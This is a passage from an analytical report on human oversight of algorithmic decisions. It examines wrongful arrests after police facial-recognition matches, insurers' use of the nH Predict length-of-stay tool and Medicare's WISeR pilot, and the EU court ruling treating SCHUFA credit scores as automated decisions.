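Yet the same terms also regulate law enforcement agencies that do use the feature in criminal investigations, presumably agencies other than police departments. If an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, the decision must come from an "appropriately trained person based on their independent examination of the identification evidence". An officer might claim to meet this duty of human review by looking closely at two photographs. AWS's separate guidance for law enforcement goes further,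 stating that a match should not be the sole basis for action that could affect civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. This guidance may be binding if it counts as technical documentation, which the terms require customers to follow.

### Christopher Gatlin and the photo line-up

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform outside St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. Months later, with no suspect, a detective submitted a still from the surveillance video to the regional mug-shot system. The face in the still was blurry and partly covered by a hood and a medical mask. According to the system's manual, an image had to be high quality to produce likely candidates, but the software returned several candidates anyway. One was Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent ties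 to the scene.

The city's policy described facial recognition results as "nonscientific" and said they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". In August 2021 detectives showed the guard photos of Gatlin and five other men, and he told them he remembered very little. Body-camera video shows him putting Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointing to another man, then wavering between the two. A detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he picked Gatlin. The Washington Post reports that this identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint.

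Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 cash bond. He spent 16 months in jail according to the Post, or about 17 according to Biometric Update, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor during a conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the video and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. By then, the lead detective had agreed in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

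The witness's choice of Gatlin's photo depended on the match in two ways. The photo was in front of the witness only because the software had returned it, and the software had returned it because it resembled the attacker. The detectives could still say that they had obeyed the sole-basis clause, because they had looked for further evidence after the match and obtained an eyewitness identification.

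The second kind of dependence would have remained even if the detectives had said nothing. A witness who always picks someone from a line-up of six might pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through an anonymous tip, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the other five, so the witness would pick him about one time in six. The witness is then 3.6 times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent. But if software selected an innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him half the time. The ratio then falls to 1.2, and the identification adds almost nothing to the evidence from the match.

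Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told the Post that police may in effect trick a witness by putting a suspect identified through facial recognition in a line-up: "Of course they're going to pick him." A detective who compares the two photos has the same difficulty. Departments still often treated line-ups and detectives' own comparisons as confirmation, according to the Post's summary of its findings in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*.

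Gatlin sued the officers, the city and the county in January 2025. That October, a federal magistrate judge let most of the challenged claims proceed, including one that the city gave officers the technology without adequate training. She had to assume that his allegations were true and did not decide whether anyone was liable. In August 2026, Gatlin added AWS as a defendant, alleging that the system was Rekognition and that it was defective.

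AWS told Biometric Update that its terms prohibit police from using face comparison in criminal investigations. It also said it does not access customers' content without their agreement, so it did not know how the St. Louis police had used Rekognition or whether they had broken its terms. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the moratorium began in June 2020, six months before the assault. If Gatlin is right about the software, the search that led to him took place despite Amazon's ban.

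AWS had more options than its statement suggests. Its current terms require customers to provide material related to their content when AWS reasonably asks for it to verify compliance, and AWS has said it will suspend or terminate Rekognition access if it determines that a customer is violating its terms. AWS can ask a police department what a face database is for without looking at the faces. It would still struggle to check the answer, because a department that searches for missing people is allowed to use the same feature.

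### Angela Lipps and another department's licence

Armed agents arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank theft in North Dakota, roughly 1,200 miles away. She spent six months in jail. In a lawsuit against the city of Fargo and one of its detectives, she alleges that the detective sought the arrest warrant based on a facial recognition result he had not corroborated. She also alleges that she had never been to North Dakota, had no transactions there and did not look like the woman on the surveillance video, and that no bank witness had identified her. According to the complaint, her home, car and belongings were gone when she was released. She is seeking $10 million.

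The detective who requested the warrant worked for the Fargo police. Police in neighbouring West Fargo held the licence for the Clearview software, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. West Fargo police say their Fargo colleagues have often asked to use it. Lipps's complaint cites West Fargo and state policies that prohibit officers from relying exclusively on a match.

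Clearview's contract terms are poorly suited to this arrangement. The March 2026 version is too recent to govern the search for Lipps's face, but it shows the problem. Clearview requires every user to complete training before searching, makes the customer, which here would be West Fargo, responsible for verification, and lets customers distribute results for official government use. Licensed users may not run searches for unlicensed colleagues in their own organisation without permission, but this clause does not mention requests from other police forces. A detective at another force could receive a candidate's name without having taken the training or agreed to verify anything.

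Police can also use this kind of lending to get around a ban. Police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches that local rules barred them from running themselves, according to the Online Journalism Awards.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the missing page of the warrant application

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because she or he thought the man's Texas driving licence was fake, and the man left. The bank's cameras had recorded his uncovered face, so this search began with a much better image than the one in St. Louis.

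*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, published by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, details what Osorio alleges happened next. The software linked a still from the video to a mug shot of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name. The detective concluded, for reasons not given in the record, that the profile was Osorio's. Pictures in the court file show two Black men who both have facial hair but differ in head shape, haircut, features and complexion.

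The detective wrote in his criminal complaint that he had found the mug shot using investigative tools and that the man in it matched the man in the video. He did not mention facial recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. He spent about two weeks in custody before he got bail, and prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Under the Florence department's policy, a match was only a lead and could not, without further investigation, establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds police need for an arrest.

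On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's suit against the detective proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime, as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

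The detective denies wrongdoing. He claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right, and pointed out that no earlier case had forbidden sole reliance on facial recognition. Judge Meredith answered that some violations are too obvious to need a precedent. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each person he passes on the street, then tells a court that he used investigative tools. The judge conceded that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he thought that trusting it without question was not very different in principle. He also said the case differed from an earlier one in which a court had excused an officer for not checking information from an FBI file.

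The department's policy did not prevent the arrest, but it counted against the detective afterwards. Meredith reasoned that the policy had put the detective on notice that he could not rely on AI alone. Someone arrested can't enforce such a sole-basis policy as a contract, but can cite it as evidence that the officer knew a match was not enough. The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge must accept Osorio's allegations as true, and the detective may still win immunity if the evidence does not support them.

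### What the Washington Post's count can show

Three lawsuits are too few to show how often police skip corroboration. The best attempt to find out is a Washington Post investigation from January 2025. Reporters used contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records on cases in which it led to arrests. At 17 of those 40, the records had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the arrest went against the department's own policy.

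The result is strong evidence that written policies often fail to control what detectives do, but weaker evidence of how common the failure is. Fifteen of 23 is 65%, but the share among the 40 departments that provided records could be anything from 38% to 80%, depending on what happened in the 17 unclear ones. The sample also isn't random. Departments that keep detailed files may be more careful than others, or reporters may have looked harder at places with known problems.

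The count also covers departments, not arrests, so a department that made one uncorroborated arrest in 500 searches counts the same as one that made fifty. Not every such arrest involves an innocent person. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, whose police later arrested Osorio. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending when the Post published.

The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests nationwide. By June 2026 there were at least 15, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The rise could come from more searches, worse police work, or more lawyers who know what to ask for. Nobody can turn either number into an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed. Only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure when the Post wrote, and a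 defendant who never learns about the search can't report that it went wrong. Clearview AI (2020) told a US senator that there had "not been a single reported abuse of its software", but the lack of reports was weak reassurance when defendants might not know about the searches.

Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black. That fits a federal test from 2019, in which some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. But eight cases aren't enough to separate the software's errors from other causes, such as which people police had photographed and searched for.

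### Whether the fault lies in police work

Defenders of the technology say these cases show bad policing. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the police usually make the mistake, and that if anything the software is "too good at its job". Clearview's lawyers at Tor Ekeland Law wrote that the investigator identifies the people in the photos by following the links to the websites where the photos appeared.

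Police also say that facial recognition leads solve crimes that would otherwise stay unsolved. They credit the technology with helping in many difficult cases, including the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators in that case treated matches as leads and also collected phone location data and social media posts. Prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions.

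The defenders are right about the individual cases. An employer's records cleared Osorio, and a detective could have asked for them before the arrest. The lawsuit in Dillon's case cites a food order placed in advance, which probably left a name and payment record that police allegedly never requested.

Their argument is less convincing as a defence of how vendors present the product. Clearview's lawyers also claimed that facial matches are "easily checked for accuracy with the naked eye". Clare Garvie, a researcher who trains defence lawyers on the subject, told the Post that people are not particularly good at telling apart unfamiliar faces that look alike. When Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates, and later testified that she had "loved" the thickness of his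 lips and cheeks. Better software makes this check harder, because the innocent people it returns look more like the culprit.

In a brochure, Clearview AI also appeals to departments that lack time, promising "early apprehensions" and help with "manpower and resource deficiencies" through leads that arrive in seconds. Checking a lead still takes as long as before, so a department that buys the software because it has too few detectives will have trouble finding the hours to request phone records, visit an employer and trace a payment for each candidate.

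Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system flagged him in September 2023 as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger's driving licence had his own photo and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger had an accomplice at the motor vehicle department, and that a sergeant told the officer to arrest him so that fingerprints could settle the matter. This looks like automation bias, because the officer explained away contrary evidence.

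Incentives at the casino may have made such arrests more likely. Biometric Update reports testimony that guards were under constant pressure to make arrests based on alerts. A former security officer there has sworn that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, while the security director estimated around 10 percent.

### Which changes would have altered the three arrests

A check on image quality would probably have stopped the search for Gatlin. The manual already advised using a good image, and according to AWS's current documentation, Rekognition's face matching does not support images in which large portions of the face are obscured. Software that rejected such images would have enforced that advice. The check would not have helped Osorio, because the camera in Florence had a clear view of the man with the cheque.

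A rule requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the face would have prevented all three arrests, if the plaintiffs' accounts are accurate. A fingerprint, a phone's location or a payment record would qualify, but not a witness's choice from a line-up built around the match or the detective's own comparison of the photos. This rule is stricter than telling police to check alibis. Gatlin couldn't prove where he had been because nobody asked him until eight months later, but the rule would have required police to find evidence that placed him on the platform.

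Detroit adopted a rule of this kind in its settlement with Williams, whom its police had arrested. Under the settlement, announced in June 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence on AI-identified suspects before seeking an arrest warrant. Unlike an internal policy, a court settlement gives someone outside the department grounds to complain if police ignore the rule. The Post, writing seven months later, gave no figures on the rule's effect. To measure it, Detroit would have to compare arrests that followed matches before and after the settlement, counting how many had independent evidence and how many ended in dismissal. The number of arrests alone would not be enough, because it could fall if police made fewer mistakes, ran fewer searches or let more culprits go.

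Telling the judge about the search would have helped Osorio most. A judge who knows that a software match is the only link can ask what other evidence the police have, and unlike them, she isn't trying to close a case. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". In Cleveland, police didn't mention a Clearview search in their application to search a murder suspect's home, and a trial judge threw out the evidence they found there, including the alleged murder weapon. Prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Police who conceal a search can therefore lose a case against someone who may be guilty, which gives them their own reason to disclose it. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

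Vendors could build part of this into the product. Clearview's software could require the searcher to name the agency and officer who requested the search, and pass on the duty to verify with the result. That might have made a difference for Lipps, whose case passed between departments. The software could also prompt an officer to state what other evidence connects a candidate to the crime before exporting that person's details for a warrant application. An officer in a hurry could enter a false answer, but he would then have signed a dated statement that a defence lawyer could ask to see.

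## Predicted length of care in US health insurance

Critics of US health insurers say that managers required staff to follow a software estimate of how long an older patient would need care after leaving hospital, although the company publicly called the estimate a guide. The best-known tool for producing these estimates is nH Predict, made by naviHealth. In the police cases, by contrast, detectives who arrested someone on the strength of a face match were often breaking their own department's policy.

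The disputed cases mostly involve Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer gains when members use less care. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). An insurer can save a lot by sending patients home early, even if they aren't ready to leave.

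### What nH Predict returns

A naviHealth employee enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The software matches the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then assesses her mobility and cognitive capacity and predicts her medical needs, length of stay and discharge date. This description comes from the health news site STAT, as summarised in AHCJ's *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

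UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020 and also owns UnitedHealthcare, an insurer that uses it. Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017. Insurers hire naviHealth to manage their members' care after a hospital stay, so unlike most vendors it supplies reviewers as well as software. It therefore can't argue, as Prudent AI can about a mortgage lender, that the customer alone controls how carefully people check the output.

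A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. He said the tool helps patients and facilities plan for discharge, and that its predictions "are estimates only".

Ross and Herman of STAT obtained records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. naviHealth's software predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that Walter had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. The Senate subcommittee describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17.

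The doctor in Walter's case gave a clinical reason as well as the estimate. But an estimate drawn from similar patients is weak evidence that a particular patient has recovered. If 100 people resembled Walter on paper and half of them needed more than 16.6 days of care, ending payment then would be too early for 50 of them. The estimate would still be good for deciding when to order a walker or arrange help at home. A nurse who examines the patient on day 16 can tell whether she needs more care.

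### How a staff target turns an estimate into a rule

Managers can make staff follow an estimated length of care without changing the software, which would still label it an "estimate". They can schedule the coverage review for the predicted discharge date, ask for a written justification only when a stay runs longer, and count the extra days against the employee who allowed them.

According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set an overall target to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days an algorithm projected, and employees who strayed from the projections risked being fired. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, dates the target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. STAT also interviewed employees who objected that the technology was overriding their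 medical judgment, even when patients obviously still needed rehabilitation.

A margin of 1 per cent leaves a case manager very little room. If she has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16 days, the total is 800 days and her margin is 8. If one patient catches an infection and needs ten more days, she misses the target unless somebody else leaves early. The target would push her towards the estimate even if she knew exactly what each patient needed and had plenty of time to read the files.

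Such a target also largely determines the override rate in advance, because staff who depart from the software's predictions are judged to be performing poorly. It can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the predicted date, the recorded lengths of stay will match nH Predict's predictions. If naviHealth then added those stays to its database, later predictions would partly reflect its earlier cut-offs.

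The evidence for the target is fairly strong, since it includes company documents as well as staff complaints, but it comes from one news organisation's investigation. The Senate subcommittee cited STAT's reporting on performance goals and published no documents of its own confirming the 1% figure. An overall target also does not show how often managers refused extensions that clinicians wanted.

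### What the Senate subcommittee found about denials

The subcommittee's majority staff, working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They looked mainly at prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the increase in post-acute denials was not visible in the public totals.

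For skilled nursing facilities, the denial rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that nH Predict caused the increase, since new managers, stricter instructions or a different reading of the criteria could also have raised denials. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

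In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested another model, which approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Committee minutes recorded "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model in May.

That explanation may be correct, since software can find a line in a long medical file that a nurse overlooked. But a tool that only searched for reasons to deny would produce the same two results. UnitedHealthcare could have found out which was true with a blind second review of a sample, like the one a lender needs to check its underwriters.

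All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and that people made all final denials. The subcommittee accepted that this might be technically true, but it found evidence that some insurers may have pressed reviewers to follow the software. CVS managers dropped a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

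Insurers have a case for shorter stays. The subcommittee's report cites research, mostly on data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and did as well as other Medicare patients or better. A long stay in a nursing facility isn't always good for the patient. This research supports ending care when a patient has recovered, but it can't justify holding the average stay to within 1% of a prediction.

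### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They are seeking to represent other members in a class action.

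The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a naviHealth spokesperson responded that the suit had no merit and that the company did not use the model for coverage determinations.

Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims. He let the contract claims continue, and later confirmed that they cover only breaches of the plan's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits (midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plaintiffs rely on plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

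Lokken was in a better legal position than the electrician with the misread bank statements, because he was a party to the insurance plan. If the plaintiffs win, an affected person will be able to sue over a promise about who makes the decision, without first persuading a vendor or regulator to act.

UnitedHealth could still argue that it kept the promise whenever a medical director signed the denial. The plaintiffs need to show how the doctor came to sign, including what the doctor saw and what would have happened to a doctor who disagreed. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents cover the goals behind nH Predict and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians'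 judgement. The order did not decide whether the plaintiffs are right, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) points out.

In August the companies asked, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), to add the filed-rate doctrine as another defence. The doctrine generally bars damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the amendment on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The new defence could reduce or defeat the claim for damages without any finding on how staff used nH Predict.

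In October 2026 HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that the case was moving towards a decision on class certification. No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that patients suing Cigna over a different automated system asked a California court in October to certify a class of 3 million.

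### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The Lokken complaint is the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

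*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it processed, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials across all the insurers. Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed naviHealth denials.

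For every 1,000 requests, naviHealth denies 140. If its patients appeal at the general rate, about 25 of the 140 appeal, 24 of them win, and 115 never appeal. The reversal rate is 97% however many of those 115 denials were wrong. If none were, naviHealth wrongly denied 24 of the 140, or 17%. The rate rises to 58% if half of the 115 were wrong, and to 99% if all of them were.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 97%. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill or confused to appeal, and their cases may be just as strong. An insurer might also reverse a denial because the hospital sent a missing record, and the first decision may have been reasonable without it. Reviewing a sample of all denials avoids the first two problems. The inspector general did this for 2019 and found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation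 requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many insurers and types of care, so it isn't an estimate for naviHealth either, but it shows how far an error rate can be from a reversal rate.

Denials that are later reversed can still harm patients. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials in the 2024 data, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. For nearly all the patients who appealed, the first review did nothing but delay their care. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some people medically necessary care, and was also concerned about those who never appealed.

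These numbers cover admission to a facility, whereas Lokken and Walter lost payment after they were admitted. In 2026 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked the three large insurers for figures on notices ending coverage, including how many patients appealed, won and then received another notice (*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, Senator Blumenthal's office). Those figures would be much more useful than the admission data for judging nH Predict, particularly if they included the predicted discharge dates.

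### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use AI to "assist" in predicting a patient's length of stay but must decide medical necessity on "the individual patient's circumstances". A separate regulation, in force since 2024, lets insurers deny post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient can't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for receiving it there.

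Both rules govern how the insurer judges the case. They are stricter than requiring a doctor's signature, because a doctor who only repeats the 16.6-day prediction would break them. A reviewer who wants to end payment has to cite something specific to this patient, such as how far she can walk or whether her wound still needs skilled nursing.

Requiring an individual assessment has a weak point, because the reviewer also sees the prediction. The subcommittee complained that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing that assessment. A medical director could base the decision on the estimate and then search the file for a clinical reason to record. An auditor would find an explanation specific to the patient, and might not detect the estimate's role without re-examining the patient's records.

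The subcommittee recommended that CMS tighten its rules for the committees that oversee prior authorisation at each insurer, so that predictive tools do not unduly influence reviewers. Such rules could cover how insurers reward staff, for example by banning targets for agreement with a prediction. Insurers could instead assess case managers through blind second reviews of their files, including approvals. This would cost money, but it would give case managers a reason to decide each patient's case correctly.

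### The WISeR pilot and vendors paid from savings

On 1 January 2026 CMS brought private AI vendors into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. It did so through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for pain, nerve stimulator implants and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Doctors may skip the prior authorisation request, but they then face a review before Medicare pays.

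The pilot has a reasonable motive. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing care that does little good. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) cites an estimate that Medicare spent $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022.

CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every denial and requires decisions to follow Medicare's existing coverage criteria. But the vendors receive a share of the savings, calculated from requests that "did not result in a paid claim", as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The clinician who is supposed to check the software therefore works for a company that earns more when she agrees with a denial than when she overturns it.

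CMS tries to offset this by taking back the vendor's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That works only if patients appeal. Suppose a vendor earns $500 for denying a particular procedure and, using the appeal rate from the nursing facility data, 18% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win. The vendor then earns an average of $410 from each wrongful denial and none of that payment from an approval. To remove that gain, CMS would have to charge the vendor about $2,280 for each reversal, in addition to taking back the $500. If half the patients appealed and won, an additional charge of $500 would be enough.

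CMS has also said it will penalise vendors for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Penalising inappropriate decisions could work well if CMS audited denials at random, because CMS would then not depend on patients to complain. Penalising high appeal rates is riskier, because a vendor can lower its rate by making appeals harder instead of making better decisions.

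The pilot has started badly. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials it questioned, Hanson reports. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington state, to submit a corrective action plan because it had missed its review deadlines, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the records, found widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients, according to Cohen (2026) in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

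Late reviews could come from poor preparation as easily as from the payment terms, and the letters don't show whether vendors denied care to earn more. The pilot's design won't show this either, because all six pilot states use the same payment model. CMS can measure the whole programme's effect on spending by comparing these states with others where doctors face no WISeR review. But separating the payment model's effect from the software's would require paying some vendors a flat fee for each review.

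Congress has so far left the pilot running. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but in July the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). CMS could extend the model to more services and states if it judges the pilot a success.

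## Scores sold to lenders, landlords and employers

naviHealth supplied reviewers along with its predictions. Most companies that score loan applicants, tenants and job seekers supply only software or data, and when an applicant complains they answer that the customer made the decision. The German credit bureau SCHUFA took this position about lenders. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, later renamed SafeRent, took it about landlords in two separate lawsuits. Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications, says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of hiring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

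The argument has worked best for a CoreLogic product that let landlords choose the criteria, and less well where the vendor's own formula set more of the criteria.

### What "based solely" means in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan can. Article 22 allows a company to make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

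The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A bank can say that a human took part because an employee confirms every refusal. A bureau that calculates scores for the bank can say that it made no decision at all.

SCHUFA made that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that it only passed information to its customers, and that they made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the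 score.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It is enough that a low score makes the applicant ineligible in practice; as the National Law Review notes, the score doesn't have to trigger the refusal automatically. The Wiesbaden court had said that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court of Justice treated the score as a decision because of this factual finding.

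The judges also saw that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could ask the bank to explain the refusal, but the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA weighted her data. SCHUFA knows, but it would have no duty to explain a decision it didn't make. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a process that the article would cover if one company ran all of it.

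Under this ruling, involving a person at the bank no longer does much to keep a score outside Article 22. SCHUFA's software calculates the score without human involvement, so once the score counts as the decision, the decision is solely automated. An underwriter who opens the file before refusing credit doesn't change that if she nearly always follows the score. A bank could comply with a clause against using the score as the sole basis by also checking income and employment, and still rely on the score heavily enough to bring SCHUFA under Article 22.

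The duties then fall on the bureau as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, so the borrower can contest the score with the company that has the formula. SCHUFA also needs a legal ground for scoring people at all. The contract exception fits poorly because the borrower's contract is with the bank. A German statute on scoring might provide the ground instead, but according to Michalsons, the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide that.

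### How a vendor could show that its score does not decide

A vendor that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to know how its customers use the score, and the refusal rate alone can be misleading. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off. Careful underwriters who never saw the score might have refused 900 of them anyway, because many may also have low incomes or unpaid debts. If those underwriters would have refused only 400, the score determined the outcome for hundreds of people.

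The vendor can learn more from low-scoring applicants whose other evidence is good. Another bank, for example, might have 200 such applicants with stable incomes and no arrears. If it lends to 120 of them, its underwriters are evidently weighing something besides the score, but if it lends to only five, they almost certainly aren't, even if the bank's written procedure requires them to.

To get these figures, the vendor needs more than a warning in the contract. The bank would have to agree to report its final decisions and the main reasons for them, let the vendor examine a sample of files, and not refuse anyone automatically for scoring below a cut-off. A term like Experian's, which tells clients to treat its services as one factor among several, is some evidence of what the parties intended, but the "draws strongly" test depends on what lenders do with the score.

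The same score may be a decision at a bank with a rigid cut-off but only evidence at a bank whose underwriters often depart from it. A bureau with hundreds of clients would have to find out which of them use its scores as decisions, or treat every score as a decision and offer everyone the safeguards. The ruling therefore gives a bureau its own legal reason to check how underwriters work, which a vendor protected by an indemnity may not have. But the bureau also has a commercial reason not to look too closely, because lenders buy scores to rely on them.

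The ruling concerns credit bureaus and the probability that someone will repay. The electrician's $4,100 isn't a probability, so a European court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning to cover the vendor of her lender's income software. The court would have good grounds to do so if the lender refused nearly everyone the software recommended declining.

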